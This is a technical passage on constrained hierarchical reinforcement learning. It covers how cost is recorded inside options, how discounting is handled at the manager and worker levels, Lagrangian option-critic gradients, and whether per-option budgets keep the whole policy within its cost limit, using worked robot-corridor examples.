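Both combinatorial methods set a hard limit on a countable resource, and the amount each action uses is known in advance, as in the earlier example of repairs. A worker can therefore stop exactly when it has used its last unit. A robot with a collision budget can't do this, because it learns how much of the budget a step used only after taking it. If it stops halfway across a wet floor, it also still has to get off, which may use more of the budget.

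## Costs incurred while an option is running

A manager needs the cost the agent incurs between consecutive decision epochs, whether it subtracts λ times cost, tests its choices against the limit, or assigns budgets. The program that runs the worker has to supply this number, and several ways of doing so look equally reasonable in code.

### Four records of the same corridor

The corridor option lasts 20 steps and crosses a wet patch that costs 1 at each of steps 8, 9 and 10. With γ = 0.99, four ways of recording this cost give four different numbers:

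| What the program records | Corridor | Limit that needs this record |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the state where the option stops | 0 | A limit on where options stop |
| A flag for any violation along the way | 1 | A limit on the chance of any violation |
| Sum of the costs of all steps | 3 | A limit on total undiscounted cost |
| Sum discounted to the option's start | 2.74 | The discounted limit of the CMDP |

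A program that runs the worker in an inner loop may pass only the last transition to the manager, so it is easy to count cost only in the end state by mistake. The far end of the corridor is dry, so the manager could then run the option a thousand times without recording any cost. Checking only the end state is enough if the limit concerns only stopping places, such as a rule against parking in front of a fire exit. A safety score for subgoals also misses the costs incurred on the way to them. The constraint in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by counting the cost of every primitive step under each subgoal.

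A flag suits dangers where one violation is as bad as three. Every episode with a violation contains at least one flagged option, so the chance of any violation is at most the expected number of flagged options. Keeping that number at 0.05 ensures that at most one episode in twenty contains a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses a similar measure, a critic's estimate of the probability that an option leads to a safety violation, such as entering a military zone or driving around a school during school hours. However, a flag cannot limit the total cost. Under a limit of 5, it would allow five runs of the corridor, which cost 15.

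HiLiTE and the evacuation planner of Hong and Williams limit undiscounted totals, so they need the plain sum. COBeTS limits a discounted total, so it needs the discounted sum. With a limit of 5, the plain sum allows one run of the corridor and the discounted sum allows two.

### When the worker changes

An estimate of an option's cost reflects the behavior of the worker that produced the data, so it becomes outdated as the worker learns. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, gives convergence guarantees for learning over options, but they do not cover this case because they assume a fixed set of options.

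How long the estimate stays wrong depends on how the program averages. If a worker has run an option 100 times at a cost of 6 and then improves to 3, an average that weights all runs equally takes another 900 runs to fall to 3.3. Moving the estimate a quarter of the way towards each new result brings it to 3.3 in about eight runs, but however long training lasts, this estimate is only about as precise as an average of seven runs.

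A manager that overestimates an option's cost avoids the option, so it collects little of the data that would correct the estimate. If the estimate is too low, perhaps because the worker has found a faster and riskier route, the manager keeps choosing the option and may exceed the cost limit until new runs raise the estimate.

The worker's own cost value, which HiLiTE's manager uses, also lags behind as the worker changes. Changing the worker slowly partly fixes this. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) updates value estimates faster than it updates the options. In an agent with a multiplier, λ should change even more slowly than the options.

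### Runs that end early

A time limit on an option causes no error if the program records the cost up to the timeout and the manager's cost value covers the rest. If the corridor option times out after nine steps, its recorded cost is 0.923, and the robot still has two wet steps ahead. Crossing them under the next option costs 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, which is discounted by a factor of 0.99⁹ = 0.914. The total is 0.923 + 0.914 × 1.99 = 2.74, as before.

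Sutton and colleagues define options so that the end of an episode also ends the current option, which is right when the task is over. But many training programs also cut episodes at a fixed length to start afresh. If such a cut comes after step 8, treating it as a real ending leaves out 1.82 of the corridor's cost of 2.74. The program should add the estimated cost-to-go from that point, discounted for the steps already taken. Because the option was still running, the right estimate is Q_C(s′, o) rather than V_C(s′), which applies when the manager chooses again.

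Planning can also cut options short, as when COBeTS, the tree search by Jamgochian and colleagues, stops a simulated option at the maximum depth. The search adds an estimate of later cost when it first creates a branch, but simulations that return to a branch at the maximum depth count all later cost as zero. In a search eight steps deep, those simulations would record no cost for the corridor.

The manager may also interrupt an option because another now looks better. Sutton and colleagues prove that interrupting an option whenever switching has a higher value than continuing never lowers the value of any state. In one of their examples, an agent travels between landmarks to reach a goal. It takes 600 steps if it runs every option to its end, 474 if it may interrupt them, and 425 by the best possible route.

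The interruption theorem concerns a single value. If that value is reward minus λ times cost, interrupting an option cannot lower it but can raise the cost. At λ = 2, for instance, an interruption that adds 5 to the reward and 2 to the cost raises the penalised value by 1. A manager that was exactly at the cost limit would then exceed it, so training has to adjust λ with interruptions switched on.

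Interruptions can also bias cost estimates. Suppose one in ten runs of a ramp option slips and incurs a cost of 10 before the manager interrupts it, while the other runs incur none. A program that updates its estimate only when an option ends by its own rule will discard the runs that slipped and estimate an average cost of 0 instead of 1. It should also record interrupted runs, with their cost and duration up to the interruption.

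### Updating the cost estimate at every step

Waiting for an option to end yields one training example per run. Intra-option learning, which Sutton and colleagues introduced for reward, yields one at every primitive step. It starts from the fact that an option's cost is the cost of its next step plus, if the option continues, the cost from the next state. If β(s′) is the probability that option o stops in s′, then

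C(s, o) = E[ c + γ (1 − β(s′)) C(s′, o) ]

After each step, the program moves its estimate Ĉ towards the right-hand side, with step size α:

Ĉ(s, o) ← Ĉ(s, o) + α [ c + γ (1 − β(s′)) Ĉ(s′, o) − Ĉ(s, o) ]

The alternative is to wait until the option stops and then move Ĉ(s, o) towards the realised sum of discounted costs. The step-by-step update also has the advantage that the program can apply it to every option that would have chosen the same action. A trip to the loading bay can therefore improve the cost estimate for an option that leads to the lift, if both take the same corridor.

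Sutton and colleagues compared the two methods in their grid of four rooms, with noisy rewards that varied by state and action. The agent chose at random among options and single actions. Step-by-step updates learned the options' expected rewards and stopping states significantly faster, even when the whole-run method used plain averages. The test suited step-by-step updates because they could also learn from the single actions. Rewards occurred at every step, whereas costs are often zero except in a few places.

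In the corridor, if all estimates start at zero, the first run changes only those for steps 8, 9 and 10. Each later run carries the cost back one more step, so the estimate at the entrance stays at zero until the ninth run. Using the realised sum with α = 1/4 would raise it to 0.69 after the first run. This early bias is dangerous because the manager underestimates the corridor's risk. Starting with high estimates would make the manager err towards caution instead.

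The realised sum has no such bias if the worker stays the same, but it varies more. If each of 20 steps independently costs 1 with probability 0.1, the undiscounted sum has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.34. Once the later estimates are accurate, the target of a one-step update at the entrance varies only with the cost of the first step, which has a standard deviation of 0.3. A common compromise is to add the actual costs of several steps to an estimate of the rest.

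Step-by-step updates also work better when the worker changes. A stored total cost depends on the worker that incurred it, so it may no longer apply to the current one. A stored primitive step records how the environment responded to an action. Since the environment has not changed, the program can reuse the step if the current worker would still choose that action.

The method requires that the option's actions and stopping rule depend only on the current state. An option with a time limit violates this unless the state includes the time since the option began. For a related method that learns the best value of each option, Sutton and colleagues prove convergence if option policies are deterministic and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. In a problem with costs, the agent would have to try dangerous actions too, so such training belongs in a simulator. Their method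 also assumes that the agent will pick the best option next. A cost critic should instead use the option the manager would choose, because assuming the lowest-cost option would underestimate the manager's costs.

### Noticing an overrun in time

A manager that compares cost with the budget only at decision epochs cannot detect an overrun until the option ends. If a step costs at most 1 and an option may last 20 steps, a robot that starts an option with almost no budget left could exceed the budget by nearly 20. Checking after every step would limit the overrun to at most 1, provided the robot can stop immediately at no further cost.

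A monitor that waits until an option has incurred cost often can't keep the total within budget. Suppose the robot enters the corridor with 1.5 of an undiscounted budget left, and step 8 costs 1. The robot then has 0.5 left, but going on would cost 2 more and turning back would cost 1. The monitor should therefore allow a step only if the cost of that step, plus the lowest cost of reaching safety afterwards, fits the remaining budget. For step 8 the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, which exceeds 1.5, so the monitor stops the robot while it is still on dry floor. The policy of Brahmanage and Kumar applies a similar test to expected cost.

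In COBeTS, the planner tracks a budget that falls by the expected cost of each step. If a step has a 1% chance of a slip that costs 10, the budget falls by 0.1 whether or not the robot slips. This suits a limit on expected cost. To keep every run within the limit, the monitor that Jamgochian and colleagues suggest adding would instead have to subtract the cost that actually occurs, and the robot would have to be able to observe that cost.

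Another approach, called shielding, blocks dangerous options before they start. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* tests it on two maps. In the larger map, an agent whose critic had been trained beforehand had almost no violations. An agent that learned its critic along the way had more, probably because it still had to discover which options were dangerous, but it had 87% and 83% fewer than two option-based baselines. In the other map, where outcomes were random, blocking options was significantly safer than blocking single actions. The corridor suggests this may be because a check on the next action alone can come when no safe action is left.

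### Options that learn together with the manager

In option-critic methods, the workers' policies and stopping rules are also learned from what happens at each step, so the cost record can be used to train them as well as the manager. Bacon and colleagues derive the gradients, which show how a small change in each part of an option would affect expected reward. Replacing every reward r by r − λc gives the gradients for the Lagrangian.

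Let Q_λ = Q_R − λQ_C be the penalised value of running an option, and V_λ = V_R − λV_C the penalised value when the manager chooses afresh. While option o is running and the agent arrives in s′, the option stops with probability β(s′). The value on arrival is therefore

U_λ(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q_λ(s′, o) + β(s′) V_λ(s′)

and the value of taking action a in state s under option o is

Q_λ(s, o, a) = r − λc + γ E[ U_λ(s′, o) ]

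The gradient for the option's policy multiplies the change in each action's probability by this value and takes the discounted sum of the results over the states and options the agent visits. An action thus becomes less likely if it leads to cost at any later time, including after the option has ended.

The gradient for the stopping rule follows from the formula for U_λ. Increasing β(s′) by a small amount ε changes the value on arrival by

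ε ( V_λ(s′) − Q_λ(s′, o) ) = −ε ( A_R(s′, o) − λ A_C(s′, o) )

where A_R = Q_R − V_R is the extra reward from continuing instead of letting the manager choose, and A_C = Q_C − V_C is the extra cost. Training therefore makes stopping more likely wherever λA_C is greater than A_R.

Suppose that, at the edge of a wet patch, continuing along the corridor brings a reward of 10 and a cost of 3, while a detour brings a reward of 6 and no cost. At λ = 1, continuing is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the detour is worth 6. If the option stopped, a manager that always picks the best option would choose the corridor again, so stopping would change nothing and the gradient is zero. At λ = 2, continuing is worth 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, so the option learns to stop and let the manager choose the detour.

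This incentive is useful because V_C includes whatever cost the robot incurs after stopping. If the option's critic counted cost only until the option ends, then at λ = 1 stopping would appear to gain 3 by avoiding the remaining cost. The true gain is zero when the manager will send the robot straight back into the corridor. The option would learn to stop at the edge of every wet patch, and the robot might never cross. Giving the option and the manager the same λ and the same full cost-to-go avoids this.

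Even when costs are accounted for correctly, learned options tend to become shorter. If the manager always picks the best option, V_λ is at least as high as Q_λ for the running option, so the gradient can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. Bacon and colleagues observed this with ordinary reward and added a margin of 0.01 to the advantage of continuing. With this margin and a λ of 0.1, an option may continue even if, at equal reward, continuing costs up to 0.1 more than switching.

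Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, derive a margin of this kind from a constraint. Their cost is the effort of deliberation, which the agent incurs each time it switches options. They start with a limit on the expected total of this cost but then replace it with a fixed penalty η per switch, which is not adjusted to meet a particular limit. The penalty adds η to the advantage of continuing because stopping causes the cost. The cost of a wet floor adds no such margin because it depends on where the robot goes. A higher η produces longer options and less deliberation, but it makes an option slower to stop when continuing becomes costly. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) proposes adaptive switching costs instead of a fixed penalty.

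### Penalising surprise instead of cost

Safe Option-Critic, by Jain and colleagues, also builds on the option-critic method, but it has neither a cost signal nor a limit. It maximises

Q(s₀, o₀) − ψ E[ δ² ]

where δ is the prediction error at the first state and option of an episode, and ψ is a fixed weight. The error is the reward of a step plus the discounted value of what follows, minus the value the agent had predicted.

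A cost that the agent can predict causes no error. If the wet patch reduces the reward by exactly 3 on every run, the agent learns to expect the loss, δ shrinks to zero and the penalty disappears. The penalty would also disappear if the loss were 300. That loss would still lower Q, but enough reward elsewhere could make up for it.

The penalty also applies only at the start of each episode. Even so, in the four-room grid, the agent visited the slippery squares less often and its total reward varied less. One likely reason is that episodes started in random squares, so over many episodes the penalty also applied next to the slippery squares. With a fixed start, the penalty would directly affect only the choices made in the starting square. Jain and colleagues suggest extending it to every state and option in the episode.

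The penalty leaves the gradient for the stopping rule unchanged, on the assumption that each option's choice of actions keeps it safe. It therefore adds no incentive to stop when an option reaches a dangerous state, whereas the term λA_C does.

Results on Atari games also show that ψ does not work like a cost limit. Compared with no penalty, ψ = 0.10 raised the average score by 19% in Ms. Pac-Man and 22% in Amidar. In Q*bert, the score rose from 16,881 to 17,642 at ψ = 0.05, then fell to 1,478 at 0.15 and 298 at 0.25. Jain and colleagues chose ψ by comparing scores at different values. To enforce a limit d, their agent would also need a cost signal, a cost critic and a multiplier that responds when expected cost exceeds d.

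## Discounting and the units of time at the two levels

A program that records the cost of every primitive step can still enforce the wrong limit if it weights those costs incorrectly. The environment's clock advances with each primitive step, while the manager's advances only when it chooses an option. If a program uses one clock where it should use the other, the manager may be more cautious than necessary, or it may exceed the limit even though its estimated cost is well below it.

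### Discounting once per decision

The correct recursion multiplies the cost-to-go after an option by γ^τ, where τ is the number of time steps the option lasts. Code written for single-level agents multiplies by γ once per transition. A manager's transition is a whole option, so this code applies a single factor of γ regardless of the option's length.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the robot will incur a cost of 100 at step 20 whether it first takes one 20-step option or ten 2-step options. Discounted per time step, this cost is 100 × 0.99²⁰ = 81.8 at the start in both cases. A manager that discounts per decision values it at 99.0 with the one long option and at 90.4 with the ten short ones. With a multiplier of 1, the manager would give up as much as 8.6 in reward to take the short options.

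Rewards have the opposite effect. A reward of 100 at step 20 is worth 99.0 after the long option and 90.4 after the short ones. A manager that discounts costs and rewards once per decision therefore tends to reach costs through short options and rewards through long ones.

The per-decision figure overestimates discounted cost. Every option lasts at least one step, so the manager never makes more choices than the robot takes steps, and each cost is weighted at least as heavily as it should be. If the estimate is within a limit on discounted cost, the true value is too. But the manager loses reward because it rejects options that the limit would allow.

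Using an option's average duration in place of τ causes an error in the other direction. Suppose an option lasts either 1 step or 199 steps, with equal probability. The average duration is 100 steps, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366. But the average of 0.99¹ and 0.99¹⁹⁹ is 0.563, so the program would underestimate all later cost by about a third. (This assumes that the later cost is the same after short and long runs.)

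Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2019), in *Per-Decision Option Discounting*, argue that discounting per decision can be useful. With standard discounting, the value of whatever follows a 100-step option is multiplied by γ¹⁰⁰, so a manager may learn little from it. In their example, an agent chooses between a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. It prefers the larger reward only if γ is high enough for the distances involved, even when it can reach either one with a single option.

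The model uses three discount factors: γ_r for rewards inside an option, γ_p for the option's duration τ, and γ_d for each decision. With γ_p = 1, an option's duration no longer affects the weight of later rewards. This introduces a bias relative to the original objective, but a suitable γ_d provably removes it. The right γ_d depends on the states where the option starts and stops. When γ_p = 1, it is the average of γ_r^τ over runs between those two states.

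Some bias may be acceptable for reward, since Harutyunyan and colleagues regard the length of a primitive step as a somewhat arbitrary choice. A cost limit leaves less freedom, because changing the discounting changes how many collisions a fixed limit, such as d = 5, allows.

### A discounted estimate and an undiscounted limit

Many limits apply to a plain total, such as 25 collisions per episode. Discounting can only reduce a total of non-negative costs, so a discounted critic underestimates it and the manager may exceed the limit. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps, under a limit of 25. With γ = 0.99 and options of 10 steps, the estimate depends on the clock:

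| Discounting | Estimated cost | Compared with the limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | Over |
| Once per decision | 31.7 | Over |
| Once per step | 5.0 | Within |

The per-decision figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / 0.01, and the per-step figure is 0.05 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) / 0.01. Discounting per step is correct for a limit on discounted cost, but here it gives the worst estimate. With that estimate, dual ascent would lower λ to zero while the robot incurred twice its allowed cost.

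The manager can also reduce its cost estimate by postponing costs. A cost of 30 at step 900 adds less than 0.004 to the discounted total at the start. If the robot left a risky job until the end, the job's cost would almost disappear from the estimate, although the job would be no safer.

### The size of the gap in ITES

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* combines an undiscounted cost limit with a discounted cost critic. The costs it reports are also undiscounted sums, averaged over 40 test episodes.

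The manager's discount factor is 0.99, and the formula for its reward applies this factor once per interval of k steps. The cost critic learns in the same way as the reward critic, so it presumably uses the same factor. In the mazes, an episode of 500 steps contains 25 intervals of 20 steps. If cost is spread evenly over these intervals, the correct discounted value at the start is (1 − 0.99²⁵) / (25 × 0.01), or about 89%, of the episode's total cost.

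The table shows how high the actual total cost could be when an accurate critic's estimate for the start state equals the limit. The figures are calculated from the published settings and assume full-length episodes.

| Task | Intervals per episode | Limit | Total if cost is spread evenly | Total if all cost falls in the last interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 25 | 28.1 | 31.8 |
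| W-shaped maze | 25 | 200 | 225 | 255 |
| Pushing | 5 | 25 | 25.5 | 26.0 |

The Safety Gym tasks use intervals of 10 steps. If an episode there lasted 1,000 steps, an evenly spread total cost of 63 would be discounted to 40, which is the limit. ITES's average measured costs were still below the limit in all of these tasks, probably because its other safety terms also reduced cost.

Discounting per decision keeps the gap between the estimated and total cost small. If ITES applied 0.99 at every step instead, the estimate in the mazes would be 20% of the total for evenly spread costs, so a cost of 126 would be estimated at about 25. Discounting per decision also causes no bias between short and long options, because every option in a given task lasts k steps.

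The worker's discount factor is 0.95 per step, which gives it a planning horizon of roughly 20 steps. The manager's is 0.99 per 20 steps, equivalent to about 0.9995 per step, which gives it a horizon of roughly 2,000 steps. This difference does not distort the cost estimate, because the worker's critic estimates only the reward for approaching the subgoal.

### Different discount factors for reward and cost

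Reward and cost may be discounted for unrelated reasons. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, mention interest rates, the falling price of computer components and the chance that equipment breaks down. A delivery company might discount its income at an interest rate but give collisions nearly full weight no matter when they happen. A programmer can also accidentally create two discount factors by using γ^τ in the cost critic and γ in the reward critic.

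Let γ_R be the discount factor for reward and γ_C the one for cost. The contribution of step t to the Lagrangian is then

γ_R^t r − λ γ_C^t c = γ_R^t ( r − λ (γ_C / γ_R)^t c )

The effective weight on cost at step t is therefore λ(γ_C / γ_R)^t. If the discount factors for cost (γ_C) and reward (γ_R) are equal, the weight is constant. If γ_C is higher, the weight rises and the best policy becomes more cautious over time. If γ_C is lower, the weight falls towards zero.

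For example, suppose the fast and slow options from earlier each last one step and the robot chooses between them forever. The fast option brings 4 more reward and 4 more cost than the slow one. Let γ_R = 0.95, γ_C = 0.99 and the limit on discounted cost be 200. Compared with always choosing the slow option, always choosing the fast one would add 4 / 0.01 = 400 to the discounted cost and 4 / 0.05 = 80 to the discounted reward. A manager that chooses by tossing a fair coin at every step meets the limit and earns 40 more discounted reward than one that always chooses the slow option.

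A manager that takes time into account does much better. It chooses the fast option at steps 0 to 67, which costs 198.0. At step 68 it chooses fast with probability 0.97, which uses the rest of the limit, and from then on it always chooses slow. Its extra reward is 77.7. (If both discount factors were 0.99, any schedule that used the whole limit would earn 200 extra, and the coin would do just as well.)

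Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995) that if at least one policy meets the constraints, there is an optimal policy that may randomise and depend on time up to a certain step, but is deterministic and depends only on the state after that. Randomisation adds at most as many actions as there are constraints. The example has one constraint, and randomisation adds one action, at step 68.

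*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) shows that, with a single discount factor and M constraints, some optimal policy depends only on the state, not on time, and randomises among at most M additional actions. With several discount factors, *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) shows that even in some unconstrained problems with finitely many states and actions, every policy that depends only on the state misses the optimum by at least some fixed amount.

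Dual ascent, the standard training loop for a Lagrange multiplier, cannot find the better schedule in the example. It uses the same λ at every step, so it always compares 4 reward with 4λ and chooses fast or slow for the whole episode. Averaged over training rounds, it gives 40 extra reward, the same as the coin flip.

The remedy is to tell the manager how many primitive steps have passed since the episode began and to let the weight on cost change with that number. Feinberg and Shwartz apply the same idea more generally. They add time to the state, which turns a problem with several discount factors into a standard one. In *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999), they also give an algorithm that finds a policy minimising one discounted cost subject to a limit on another cost with a different discount factor.

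Lowering γ_C below γ_R is more dangerous. With the example's two factors swapped (γ_R = 0.99 and γ_C = 0.95) and a limit of 40, the best policy is slow for about 13 steps and fast forever after. It meets the discounted limit, but its undiscounted cost grows without bound. A designer who lowers the cost critic's discount factor to make learning easier may get a robot that is slow only at the start.

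### How Harb and colleagues discount switching

Harb and colleagues' fixed penalty for switching options can have its own discount factor, written here as γ_D. They tested γ_D = γ, which makes the agent take all future switches into account, and γ_D = 0, which makes it consider only the switch it might make on arriving in the next state. With the second setting, the agent needs no separate value estimate for the penalties, but it ignores the possibility that one switch now might prevent several later.

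The table shows the best score for each setting on four Atari games, with the penalty size η chosen separately for each game.

| Game | No switching cost | γ_D = 0 | γ_D = γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 880 | 777 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 5,400 | 8,700 |
| Breakout | 395 | 430 | 416 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 20,100 | 19,745 |

The short-sighted setting had the highest score in three of the four games, although Harb and colleagues report results for only three values of η with it, compared with six for γ_D = γ. Its best scores all came from η = 0.020. With γ_D = γ, the scores varied more erratically. On Asterix, they were 700 at η = 0.010, 8,700 at 0.025 and 2,450 at 0.030.

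Ignoring later switches is acceptable here because the penalty only encourages longer options. It would not work for a limit on the number of switches, because with γ_D = 0 the estimate can never exceed one, so an agent with a limit of five would always seem to meet it.

### Cost per decision and cost per unit of time

The owner of a robot that works continuously may want to limit cost per hour rather than per episode. Suppose one option costs 2 and lasts 20 steps, and another costs 1 and lasts 2 steps. The long option costs twice as much per decision, but only 0.1 per step, against 0.5 for the short one. A limit of 1.5 per decision would rule out the long option and allow the short one, even though the short one costs five times as much over the same period.

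The correct long-run rate is total cost divided by total duration. If the manager alternates between the two options, it incurs a cost of 3 every 22 steps, or 0.136 per step. Averaging their separate rates would incorrectly give 0.3. To keep the long-run rate within a limit of m per step, the manager can assign each option the value C − mτ, where C is the option's cost and τ is its duration, and require the average value to be at most zero. With m = 0.2, the value is 2 − 4 = −2 for the long option and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the short one, so each run of the long option offsets about three runs of the short one.

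Duration affects switching costs in the same way. Harb and colleagues consider an option that continues after each step with probability κ and incurs a cost η when it ends. They divide η by the expected discounted duration, 1/(1 − γκ), to get a cost of (1 − γκ)η per step. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95, this is about 0.06η, compared with η for an option that always lasts one step.

Cost per step is the wrong measure if the amount of work is fixed instead of the time. If either option delivers the robot's only parcel, the short one is better because it costs 1 instead of 2. A limit on cost per step also lets the manager meet the limit by wasting time. If the robot waits for 18 steps at no cost after the short option, its cost per step falls from 0.5 to 0.05, although each parcel still costs 1.

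Long-run averages are also unaffected by anything that happens only for a limited time. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that if an agent reaches a goal and stays there with no further reward, its average reward is zero whichever goal it chose. Likewise, after a task ends, the long-run average cost tends to zero however many collisions the robot had on the way. A limit on long-run average cost therefore does not constrain tasks that end.

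Combining discounted reward with average cost can leave a problem with no best policy, as Feinberg and Shwartz note. Suppose the robot has the fast and slow options and the limit on average cost is zero. The robot can choose fast for the first N steps and slow forever after, because costs in the first N steps do not affect the long-run average. A larger N always earns more discounted reward, but a robot that never switches to slow has an average cost of 4, which exceeds the limit.

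### Remedies and what they cost

For a limit on discounted cost, the remedy is to record τ and discount by γ^τ, as Jamgochian and colleagues do. However, learning from real durations adds variance. If an option lasts either 1 or 199 steps and is always followed by a cost of 10, the discounted value of that cost is 9.9 after 1 step and 1.4 after 199. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that includes the difference between γ_p raised to the shortest duration and γ_p raised to the longest, which is zero when γ_p = 1. Learning the average of γ^τ for each pair of starting and stopping states avoids the bias but requires estimating many more numbers.

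For a limit on total cost, the most direct remedy is an undiscounted cost critic with a finite horizon. This critic needs the time remaining as an input, because a robot that incurs a cost of 0.05 per step has a remaining cost of 50 at the start of a 1,000-step episode but only 5 at step 900. It can also be less stable than a discounted critic, because errors persist until the episode ends instead of shrinking with each update. If every update is too low by 0.01, the total error can reach 1 with γ = 0.99 per step but 10 over 1,000 undiscounted steps.

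Options reduce this problem because the manager's critic makes one update per decision. With options of 10 steps, 1,000 steps require a chain of 100 updates, and the total error in the same example is 1. In ITES's mazes, discounting hardly improves stability, because over 25 decisions a constant error adds up to 22 times its size with γ = 0.99 and 25 times without discounting. An undiscounted critic would therefore close the gap with little loss of stability, although the manager would then have different discount factors for reward and cost. The ideal weight on cost would rise by 27% between the first decision and the last, and the manager could account for this rise or ignore it at a small loss.

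The planner in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* avoids these mismatches by discounting neither reward nor cost, and its episodes last at most T steps. However, errors in the learned segment costs add up along a path, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the total error may grow as a higher limit allows longer paths through hazards.

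A designer can also keep the discounted critic and convert the limit. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) multiplies discounted cost by one minus the discount factor to put it on the same scale as average cost per step. A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, and dividing that by 1 − 0.99 gives a discounted limit of 2.5. The robot that incurs 0.05 per step has a discounted cost of 5.0, so it violates the converted limit, as it should.

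Converting the limit adds no variance and leaves the critic's training unchanged, but it is accurate only if costs are spread evenly. A robot that incurs nothing for 300 steps and then a single cost of 50 has a discounted cost of 2.45, which is within the converted limit. To rule out all such cases, the designer would have to multiply the original limit by the weight of the last step. For 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, this would reduce a limit of 25 to about 0.001, which allows almost no cost. For the 25 decisions in ITES's C-shaped maze, it would reduce the same limit to 19.6, which may be an acceptable loss.

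## Whether bounds on single options bound the whole policy

Even if a program records every primitive cost and discounts it correctly, its designer may prefer to check each option separately, because every change to the manager requires a new test of the whole robot. Keeping every option within its budget keeps the robot within its limit if the budgets hold for the states where the options actually start and add up to no more than the limit over all the calls the manager makes.

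### When the budgets add up

Let bₑ be the budget for the call at epoch e, where the manager starts option oₑ in state sₑ at step tₑ. Assume that

- each call's expected cost, given the state where it actually starts, is at most its budget: C(sₑ, oₑ) ≤ bₑ
- the expected discounted sum of the budgets is at most the limit: E[ Σ γ^(tₑ) bₑ ] ≤ d

Then the policy's expected discounted cost is at most d. The proof is short because the cost recursion has already been unrolled into a sum over options:

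V_C(s₀) = E[ Σ γ^(tₑ) C(sₑ, oₑ) ] ≤ E[ Σ γ^(tₑ) bₑ ] ≤ d

Replacing each option cost by its budget can only raise the sum, since every weight γ^(tₑ) is positive.

The costs of different calls need not be independent, because expected costs add up even when the costs are dependent. Independence does matter for a CVaR limit like the one in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, whose planner adds whole cost distributions. Budgets may also differ from run to run and depend on anything that happened before the call. If the worker takes its budget as an input, C(sₑ, oₑ) must be the worker's expected cost under that budget.

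In the corridor example, each run costs 2.74, and a second run starts at step 20, where costs are discounted by a factor of 0.818. If the manager makes the second run in only half of its episodes, the expected discounted sum of the 2.74 budgets is 2.74 + 0.5 × 0.818 × 2.74 = 3.86. This is within a limit of 4 on expected cost, although an episode with both runs costs 4.98. The planner in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* also multiplies each activity's cost by the probability of executing it, but without discounting.

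### Repeated calls

A bound on the cost of one call does not limit the number of calls. Suppose every option costs at most 1 and lasts at least 10 steps, with γ = 0.99. The call at epoch e cannot start before step 10e, so the total is at most

1 + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) = 10.5

A manager reaches this total if it forever repeats a 10-step option that costs exactly 1. Under a limit of 1, it would exceed the limit more than tenfold while every call kept its bound. To be safe with any manager, a bound that is the same for all options must be at most (1 − 0.99¹⁰) d, or 0.096 d. The shortest option determines how strict this is:

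| Shortest option | Highest total if each call costs at most 1 | Safe bound for every call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100 | 0.010 d |
| 10 steps | 10.5 | 0.096 d |
| 20 steps | 5.5 | 0.18 d |
| 100 steps | 1.6 | 0.63 d |

A single 1-step option in the set therefore reduces the safe bound for all the others to a hundredth of the limit. The designer can avoid this by making each budget depend on the option's own duration. If an option lasts τ steps, let its budget be (1 − γ^τ) d. The discounted budget of the call at epoch e is then

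γ^(tₑ) (1 − γ^(τₑ)) d = (γ^(tₑ) − γ^(tₑ₊₁)) d

When these terms are added, each γ^(tₑ₊₁) cancels against the next term, so the sum is at most d regardless of how many options the manager calls or in what order. A 100-step option has a bound of 0.63 d, even if the set also contains single actions. If an option's duration is random, the expected value of γ^τ from the start state replaces γ^τ.

Under this rule, the 20-step corridor option gets a budget of 0.182 d. Its cost of 2.74 fits this budget if d is at least 2.74 / 0.182 = 15.05, which is the cost of running the corridor forever.

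Without discounting, if the robot may run forever, no positive bound per call guarantees that total cost stays within the limit d. In an episode of 1,000 steps with options of at least 10 steps, the manager can make up to 100 calls, so the safe uniform bound is d/100 per call. The duration rule gives each option a fraction of d equal to its fraction of the episode's steps, so a 20-step option gets d/50.

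### Start states that are rare in training

Suppose an option for leaving the loading bay costs nothing from nine tenths of the states where it starts in training, and 10 from the remaining tenth, where the robot faces a row of shelves. In training, its average cost is 1, which meets a budget of 1. But if the manager always sends the robot to the shelves before calling the option, each call costs 10.

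A trained manager could easily do this, because it chooses where options start to increase reward. If the parcels with the highest reward are on those shelves, it will go there more often as it learns. A manager that treats the option's cost as 1 from every state does not account for the tenfold increase in cost caused by its own choices.

An option's training average can be further from its expected cost under the manager when the manager starts the option in a different mix of states than training did. If the manager starts an option in each state at most k times as often as training did, the option's expected cost is at most k times its training average. In the loading bay, a manager that starts a fifth of its calls by the shelves has k = 2 and an average cost of 2, while one that always starts there has k = 10.

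One remedy is to require the bound to hold from every state where the option may start, which means a budget of 10 for the loading bay option. Alternatively, the designer can bar the option from starting in the states by the shelves, so that it incurs no cost wherever the manager may call it. The manager will then need another option for leaving the shelves, but that option can have its own, larger budget. Within a fixed plan, Hong and Williams's condition on where each activity starts also avoids the problem.

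### Budgets refilled by luck

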